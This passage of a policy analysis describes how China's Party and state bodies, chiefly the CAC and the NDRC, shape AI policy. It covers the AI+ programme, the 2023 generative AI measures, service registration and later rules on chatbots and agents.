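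So the session did not create AI+. It may have sped up the plan or changed its contents, but the timing suggests that much of the drafting was already under way. Xi spoke only 14 weeks before the meeting that approved the Opinions. That is little more than the time it takes to prepare a single study session lecture, and the plan concerns nearly every ministry. The State Council also did not cite the session, whereas the industry ministry's blockchain document had cited a Politburo study session. The public record doesn't rule out that officials used a draft of the plan to prepare Xi's speech, in which case the shared wording would have come from the plan.

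The evidence also doesn't show that the government came up with AI+ by itself. A premier's work report is the first public sign of many policies, and the Party's leaders could have agreed on this one in private before Li delivered the report.

The earlier national AI plan shows the same difficulty more clearly, because the government issued it more than 15 months before the Politburo's first study session on AI. The State Council released the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan in July 2017 to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) led the execution, setting up advisory committees and directing money to research and applications. The Politburo held its session on 31 October 2018, with a lecture by Gao Wen of Peking University. ChinaTalk presumes that the session clarified how officials should interpret and carry out the existing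 plan.

The 2018 Politburo session followed a plan, while the 2025 session came between the announcement of a programme and the detailed plan for it. In both cases, the Party's top leader seems to have used the session to put his authority behind work in progress and adjust its emphasis. The documents don't show either session starting a policy that the State Council then wrote up. The more visible change between the two plans is that coordination within the government moved from the science ministry to the economic planner. This fits a programme whose main purpose is now to get the rest of the economy to use AI rather than to develop the technology.

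### The programme in 2026

In March 2026, Li included AI+ in his work report for the third year running. According to Xinhua's *China to create new forms of smart economy* (2026), he promised to expand the programme, speed up the use of smart devices and AI agents, and encourage large-scale commercial use in key industries.

The Politburo took up the subject on 30 July, at a regular meeting on the economy. Xinhua's *CPC leadership sets out economic priorities for H2 of 2026* (2026) reports that the Politburo called on officials to "deeply implement the AI Plus Initiative", foster new forms of the smart economy and improve AI governance. The Party's leaders were describing the programme in language that the government had already published. "Deeply implement" is in the Chinese title of the State Council's 2025 Opinions, and Li's report in March had included new forms of the smart economy.

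On general economic policy, instructions passed quickly from the Politburo to the State Council. The State Council held an executive meeting the day after the Politburo met. According to Xinhua's *Chinese premier chairs State Council executive meeting* (2026), it repeated the Politburo's call for "innovation-driven, high-quality and sound economic development" and for a good start to the new five-year plan.

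Three more documents followed in October, each with different signatories. On 9 October the CCP Central Committee and the State Council jointly issued Opinions on "new quality productive forces", Xi's term for growth based on advanced technology and higher productivity. Opinions signed by both bodies carry the most weight. The AI+ item, one of 19, covers AI phones, humanoid robots, computing power and bases for testing AI in particular industries, and ends with a sentence on risk.

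That sentence is Xi's, from April 2025. The Central Committee and the State Council used the same verb, 构建 ("build"), and the same Chinese terms in the same order: technology monitoring (技术监测), risk warning (风险预警) and emergency response (应急响应). They also repeated the aim of ensuring that AI is safe, reliable and controllable (安全、可靠、可控). The State Council's 2025 Opinions had used "establishing and improving" for these systems, so the joint document seems to return to Xi's wording.

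The repetition shows how long a leader's wording can last, but it is weak evidence about progress. Perhaps officials had built nothing they could report after nearly 18 months. The minister of state security was still calling for a comprehensive risk-control system in September 2026. But drafters also have good reason to copy Xi's sentences word for word, whatever the state of the work.

The 9 October Opinions also brought in the office of the Party's commission for the economy to work with the NDRC on planning, coordinating ministries and regions, and monitoring results. This arrangement covers the whole policy on new quality productive forces, of which AI+ is a small part, so it doesn't show that the Party office has taken over AI+ from the NDRC.

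On 21 October the General Offices of the CCP Central Committee and the State Council published Opinions on linking scientific and industrial innovation. The Opinions rank one step lower, and their only sentence on AI+ calls for carrying it out fully and bringing AI to every industry. Elsewhere in the document, the two General Offices called for better laws on AI and biotechnology and for experiments with regulatory sandboxes. They named no ministry as coordinator and told all regions and departments to carry out the document under the Central Committee's leadership. Officials from MOST explained the document publicly, which suggests that the ministry had a large part in writing it.

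Two days later, the State Council's General Office alone issued Opinions on AI and employment, without a Party signature. They are the most practical of the three documents, with 18 tasks in six areas. The tasks include training programmes, an assessment of the risks to jobs when employers adopt AI, protections for people who work alongside AI systems, and monitoring of AI's effects on employment. At every level of government, human resources departments and development and reform departments (the NDRC and its local counterparts) must coordinate the work. Much of this expands on a few lines about jobs in the 2025 plan. Xi's published remarks in April did not mention jobs.

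AI+ began in public as half a sentence in a premier's speech, then became a State Council plan, and only later appeared in a document signed by the Central Committee. This is the reverse of the order one would expect if the Party always decided first and the government then carried out its decisions. It shows that the Party can add its formal authority to a programme long after the government has started on it, though it doesn't show what the leaders had agreed in private.

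### Activity and results

In November 2025 the State Council's General Office followed the AI+ plan with Opinions on finding and opening up practical uses for new technology. GMT8 Press' *State Council* (2025) lists the same six areas for AI. In September 2026 the industry ministry published an implementation plan for AI in the software industry, according to the business news outlet Yicai.

Provinces and state-owned companies had started earlier. Liaoning, a north-eastern province with a lot of heavy industry, responded to AI+ by setting a target of a 100 billion yuan AI industry by 2027. Across the country, local governments and state-owned companies hurried to adopt DeepSeek's models, even though many were deep in debt. The Carnegie Endowment attributes the rush partly to provincial leaders' political incentives to attract investment and look competent, and compares it to the scramble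 to buy and promote AI after the 2017 plan. Private investors were more cautious. Venture capital funding for Chinese AI start-ups fell by almost half in the first quarter of 2025 compared with a year earlier.

There is much less evidence of results. In his March 2026 work report, Li said that the use of AI in industry had "gathered pace" in 2025, according to CGTN (2026), the state's international broadcaster. He added that the core industries of the digital economy had grown to more than 10.5% of GDP and that China had written or revised 583 national standards in key areas. Neither number measures AI+, because the digital economy includes much besides AI, and a standard can help AI spread but doesn't show that it has. Liaoning's target has a similar weakness, because a province can build a large AI industry without changing how its steelworks and hospitals operate.

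A useful test of the programme would combine the penetration rate, which the State Council promised to raise above 70% by 2027, with some measure of what companies and public services gain from using AI. Outsiders can't check whether the programme is on course without a definition of the rate.

In the 9 October Opinions, the CCP Central Committee and the State Council warned officials against creating bubbles and chasing novelty, and threatened to hold them responsible if a rush of blind investment led to major losses. The warning applies to all advanced industries and gives no examples from AI, but it comes from the same leaders who are urging local officials to carry out AI+ in full.

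## The Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission and its regulator

The State Council runs AI+ through its economic planner, but most of the binding rules on AI come from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the office of the Party's Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission (CCAC). The commission's own staff write many of the rules and help enforce them, so the Party doesn't need to pass its decisions in this field to a separate agency.

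### From internet office to central commission

The regulator is older than the commission. In May 2011 the State Council's General Office set up the State Internet Information Office to clean up online content and unify the work of the agencies that policed it. The new office began as part of the State Council Information Office, which was the government name of a Party propaganda office (Jamie Horsley, *Behind the Facade of China's Cyber Super-Regulator*, DigiChina, 2022).

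In February 2014 a new Party leading group on cybersecurity and digital policy held its first meeting. Xi Jinping chaired the group, and its vice-chairs were Li Keqiang, then premier, and Liu Yunshan, who oversaw propaganda. The internet office merged with the leading group's office. That August the State Council authorised the reorganised body to manage online content and enforce the rules governing it. The body kept its Chinese name but became the CAC in English.

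The Party upgraded the leading group to a central commission in March 2018. Zhuang Rongwen became head of the commission's office that summer while also serving as deputy head of the Party's propaganda department, according to Beijing Review's *New Cyberspace Affairs Head* (2018). Zhuang was still running the CAC in June 2026, when Trivium China's *CAC chief sharpens the focus on critical-infrastructure security* (2026) reported on his essay about the digital economy.

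Xi chaired the commission at first, but Sheehan reports that Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, now does. The reason is unclear. Xi may consider the field less pressing than in 2014, or he may trust Cai to run it. In either case, the CAC still has close access to the top leadership. Outsiders know very little about how the commission uses its authority. By August 2022, more than four years after the upgrade, Horsley had found no public report of any meeting.

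### One office, two names

In a March 2018 notice, the State Council described the CAC as "a single institution with two nameplates" and placed it among the bodies directly under the Central Committee. The notice listed the State Council's components with bullets and the CAC without one. The Party name comes first in official usage. DigiChina wrote in 2022 that the CAC's website alternated between a banner with the hammer and sickle and one with the State Council's logo.

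The office uses its state name, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), with companies and foreigners. Under that name, it makes rules, licenses online news services, punishes violations and represents China in international meetings. Under its Party name, it serves a commission that draws its members from many agencies and sometimes issues policy documents jointly with state bodies.

Cybersecurity reviews, which examine whether a company's products or activities threaten national security, involve both roles. The CAC, which uses a state name, announces and conducts the reviews. Under the CAC's own rules, however, the CCAC, a Party commission, leads the process and has a final approval role.

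The name on a document shows the capacity in which the office chose to act, but it is a poor guide to who made the decision. It does not show whether the commission discussed the matter, who wrote the text or which ministry objected. Even a complete count of documents under each name would exclude instructions that the Party never published.

### Legal powers and accountability

An August 2014 authorisation from the State Council gave the CAC its first legal basis for regulating companies. The 2016 Cybersecurity Law consolidated its position as the main regulator of online content, according to The Diplomat's *In a League of Its Own* (2023). Two laws passed in 2021 added powers over data security and personal information. Although the CAC belongs to the Party, its formal power over companies comes from the State Council and the legislature. The 2025 regulations warned central commissions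 against taking over other bodies' functions, but statutes give the CCAC's office regulatory functions of its own.

Horsley objects that the CAC uses these powers without being clearly subject to the law that governs other regulators. State Council agencies normally issue binding departmental rules, and the CAC is formally outside the State Council. The statutes refer to the CAC and "State Council departments", where one would expect "other State Council departments" if the CAC were one of them. This left it unclear whether the CAC's rules were departmental rules.

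The legislature has since weakened this part of the objection. In 2023 it revised the Legislation Law to let institutions specified by law make departmental rules too, and the CAC seems to fit that category.

The CAC's accountability is less clear. When Horsley wrote, it published no budget, organisational chart or annual report on open government, although most administrative agencies must publish such information. It also had no general appeal procedures covering all the fields it regulates. Its older rules on enforcing content law allowed companies to appeal and sue, but Horsley found no lawsuit against the central CAC. In 2019 a court held that the CAC's counterpart in Harbin was not an administrative organ and could not be sued. In 2020, however, the Shanghai counterpart apparently accepted its status as a defendant, in a case that the court dismissed for another reason.

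Horsley's main example is DiDi, a ride-hailing company. In July 2021 the CAC opened a cybersecurity review of DiDi two days after the company raised $4.4 billion on the New York Stock Exchange. The rules at the time did not clearly cover share sales abroad. Eight days after opening the review, the CAC proposed a revision that did. A year later it fined DiDi $1.2 billion and withheld the full decision, citing national security.

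The CAC usually publishes draft rules for comment and often works with other agencies on them. The State Council has also endorsed the principle that merged bodies should count as administrative agencies when they do the state's work. But the chance to comment on a draft does not replace the chance to challenge a decision, which DiDi's case suggests is much weaker.

### The 2023 rules on generative AI

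The CAC consulted widely on the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, China's first binding rules specifically on generative AI. It published a draft on 11 April 2023, less than five months after the release of ChatGPT. Sun and Zeng (2023) explain in *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation* that the CAC worried mainly that people would use the technology to spread false or sensitive information and mobilise the public.

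Companies and scholars objected that parts of the draft were unworkable. The Carnegie Endowment describes an unprecedented reaction in which researchers published proposed amendments and technology companies, particularly Baidu, lobbied quietly. Baidu had released a chatbot to invited users a month before the draft. The final text came out on 10 July and took effect on 15 August.

The table compares the draft, as translated in DigiChina's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023), with the final text in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023).

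| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final text, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Research and internal use | No explicit exemption | Exempt if the organisation offers no service to the public |
| Training data | Providers must ensure that data is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers must take effective measures to improve these qualities |
| Output | Must be "true and accurate" | Providers must take effective measures to make it more accurate and reliable |
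| Prohibited content | Retrain the model within three months to prevent a repeat | Stop and remove it, correct the model and report it, with no fixed deadline for retraining |
| Security assessment | Every service for the public | Services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people |
| Users' real names | Providers must require them | No explicit requirement |
| Fines | Up to 100,000 yuan where existing laws set no penalty | No separate fine, but penalties under existing laws still apply |

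The narrower security assessment is the best evidence that outsiders influenced the text. According to Sun and Zeng, seven Chinese scholars had proposed limiting it to services that could affect public opinion or mobilise people, and the final rule does so. For most other changes, the only evidence is that companies and experts had asked for something similar. China's leaders also had their own reasons to soften the rule, since the economy was weak and Chinese models had fallen behind American ones.

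The final text dropped both the fine and the real-name requirement, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2023), but these changes mattered less than they might appear to. The draft had based the real-name duty on the Cybersecurity Law, which remained in force. The deleted fine was about $14,000, trivial for a large technology company, and the CAC could still use the laws under which it had fined DiDi $1.2 billion. The new exemption for research and internal use probably helped developers more, because it let them build and test a model before they had to satisfy the regulator.

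### Who signed the rules

The CAC had issued the draft alone, but six other agencies joined it in signing the final text: the NDRC, the ministries of education, science and technology, industry, and public security, and the broadcasting regulator. The final text also added articles on promoting innovation, sharing computing resources and opening up public data. Sun and Zeng, who compare the two versions in *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, see the longer list of signatories as a sign that the CAC had become less prominent and that other agencies would promote the technology.

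The NDRC signed second, after the CAC. The Carnegie Endowment notes that signature order is one measure of influence in the Chinese bureaucracy, with consequences for budgets and careers. The order doesn't show what any agency contributed. According to Sun and Zeng, the CAC gave its internal approval on 23 May, 13 days after the consultation closed and almost seven weeks before publication. The other agencies may have negotiated changes during those weeks or been slow to sign.

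Frances Du, an investor quoted by BNN Bloomberg (2023), said the involvement of seven agencies made it harder to predict how officials would carry out the rules.

### Registration, testing and enforcement

A company usually has to go through the CAC before it launches a chatbot for the Chinese public. Article 17 of the Interim Measures requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing for any service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The filing system came from the CAC's earlier rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022.

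In practice, a company files its algorithms with the central CAC and its generative AI service with the provincial one, according to Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) in *Cybersecurity 2026*. The CAC also has models tested before release. Its standards body, TC260, turned the general duties into technical requirements, and specialist CAC teams checked how reliably models gave acceptable answers to politically sensitive questions.

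Companies treat a completed "filing" under the Interim Measures as permission to launch, though the word suggests a formality. Eleven companies had reportedly obtained that permission by 4 September 2023, within three weeks of the rules taking effect. The CAC registered 64 services in 2023 and 238 in 2024, according to the Carnegie Endowment. The total had reached 796 by the end of February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative ai service information*. Another 481 applications had gone through a simpler registration with local offices because they ran on models that other companies had already filed.

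These figures show that companies have still launched many services under the system. The figures don't cover how many applications the CAC rejected, how long companies waited, or what developers removed from their models to pass.

The CAC is China's most powerful internet regulator, but it depends on other agencies for some of its enforcement. Article 16 makes the CAC and the other departments responsible for enforcing the rules, each within its existing responsibilities. Providers must explain their training data and algorithms to inspectors. Officials can issue warnings, order corrections and suspend a service, or impose the penalties in other laws. The police handle violations of public security law. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the CAC notifies "relevant organs", which take technical measures such as blocking it.

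### From content to other risks

The CAC's first rules on algorithms were mainly about control of information. The 2022 rules covered recommendation algorithms, which chose people's news for them, and rules on deepfakes followed in January 2023. Some provisions were too vague to enforce, such as a duty to "actively transmit positive energy", but the rules gave officials experience of working with AI companies. In March 2025 regulators adopted requirements to label AI-generated content visibly and in the file's metadata. These also concern information, but they protect people from fraud in addition to protecting the Party from rumours.

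On 10 April 2026, the CAC and four other departments issued rules for AI services that simulate a human personality in continuing emotional interaction with users. The rules took effect on 15 July. They bar these services from producing content for minors that could encourage unsafe behaviour or provoke extreme emotions, according to Xinhua's *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors* (2026). Fudan University's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026) lists users' emotional dependence among the risks that prompted the rules.

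Regulators also turned to ethics and AI agents. Measures of 20 March 2026 require organisations whose AI work raises ethical risks to set up ethics committees, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. In *China's new AI rules*, Zhao points to stolen passwords, leaked company data and hidden instructions that trick agents into unauthorised actions. Zhao sees the new rules as a response to gaps in the 2023 measures, which focused on content, algorithms and data.

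Sheehan likewise thinks that the CAC has expanded its focus over about two years to include psychological harm, cyberattacks and the practical risks of agents. The non-binding Safety Governance Framework, from the CAC's standards body, goes furthest in addressing these risks. The CAC still controls content, and even the rules on human-like chatbots work partly by restricting what a model may output.

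### The NDRC as coordinator

A division of labor in which Party bodies control speech and state bodies promote growth may partly explain the CAC's position. Ma, in an academic study of internet regulation, described such a division and argued that the Party leadership had at least implicitly accepted it. Consistent with this, a Party institution wrote a strict draft of the Interim Measures, and the economic ministries joined a final version that said more about development. However, the CAC remained the first signatory of the softer text and now regulates much more than speech.

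The NDRC is the CAC's main counterweight. According to Sheehan, ChatGPT's release alarmed China's leaders, who reconsidered the balance between controlling technology companies and encouraging them, and apparently asked the NDRC to coordinate AI policy across departments. No public document confirms the assignment. Sheehan has heard that an NDRC vice-chair leads a working group of several departments, but he can't confirm this and doesn't know how well the coordination works. He also co-wrote the Carnegie Endowment's similar account, so it is not independent confirmation.

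There is public evidence that the NDRC has a larger role. It has been the second signatory on key AI regulations since mid-2023, including the 2026 rules on human-like chatbots, and it coordinates the execution of AI+. It has also tried to have new regulations assessed for their impact on the economy and business confidence before they take effect, which could give it some influence over the CAC's rules. None of this proves that it can overrule the CAC, because a coordinating agency may only be able to arrange meetings and ask for comments.

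The NDRC also has ties to the leadership. Vice-premier He Lifeng used to run it, and Sheehan describes its current head, Zheng Shanjie, as He's protégé. Executive vice-premier Ding Xuexiang oversees it within the State Council. Because senior Party leaders stand behind both the CAC and the NDRC, a dispute between them would not simply be one between the Party and the government.

In October 2025 the two agencies jointly issued guidelines on the use of large AI models in government offices. According to a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* is meant to carry out the decisions of both the Party and the State Council. Suggested uses include answering the public's questions, speeding up paperwork and predicting natural disasters.

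Some of the guidelines deal with cost. Counties should reuse the computing power and models of higher-level governments, and officials should avoid "digital formalism", meaning technology for show. Others deal with security. China Daily reports that officials must not enter state secrets into models that lack clearance for them, and that AI should only assist staff, partly because models can invent facts. The NDRC and the CAC both signed the whole text, and nothing public shows whether the NDRC wrote the provisions on cost and the CAC those on security. The agencies call the guidelines a "basic reference" for departments, which makes them weaker than the Interim Measures.

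### Data and science

The CAC lost some of its power over data in 2023, when the leadership created the National Data Administration under the NDRC. The CAC had treated data mainly as something to protect and control, while the new agency's job is to make data useful to the economy. Its first director had been a deputy director of the CAC for two years, and Sheehan suggests the appointment may have been a political compromise.

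This transfer was unusual because it moved some responsibilities from a Party institution to a government one, while the 2023 reorganisation otherwise moved a good deal of authority towards the Party. The Diplomat's *What Is the State of the Chinese State* (2023) found it notable that the leadership had made the data agency a state institution, after placing the CAC directly under the Central Committee in 2018. The CAC kept its role in regulating data security and personal information.

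In the same reorganisation, the Party revived the Central Science and Technology Commission under Ding Xuexiang and put its office in the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST). The minister, Yin Hejun, also directs that office. Sheehan compares this arrangement to the one between the CAC and the CCAC, but MOST is still a State Council ministry that houses a Party office, while the CAC is a Party institution with a state name.

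MOST gave up some peripheral work, such as agricultural science, to focus on strategy, planning and the technologies for which China depends on other countries. People in China have told Sheehan that the ministry is meant to resemble the White House's science policy office, though unlike that office it also allocates research money. Its closer ties to the Party have not given it more say over AI rules. MOST co-signed the Interim Measures in 2023 but not the 2026 rules on human-like chatbots. Sheehan reports that the industry ministry took the lead when regulators turned MOST's early work on ethics reviews into binding rules.
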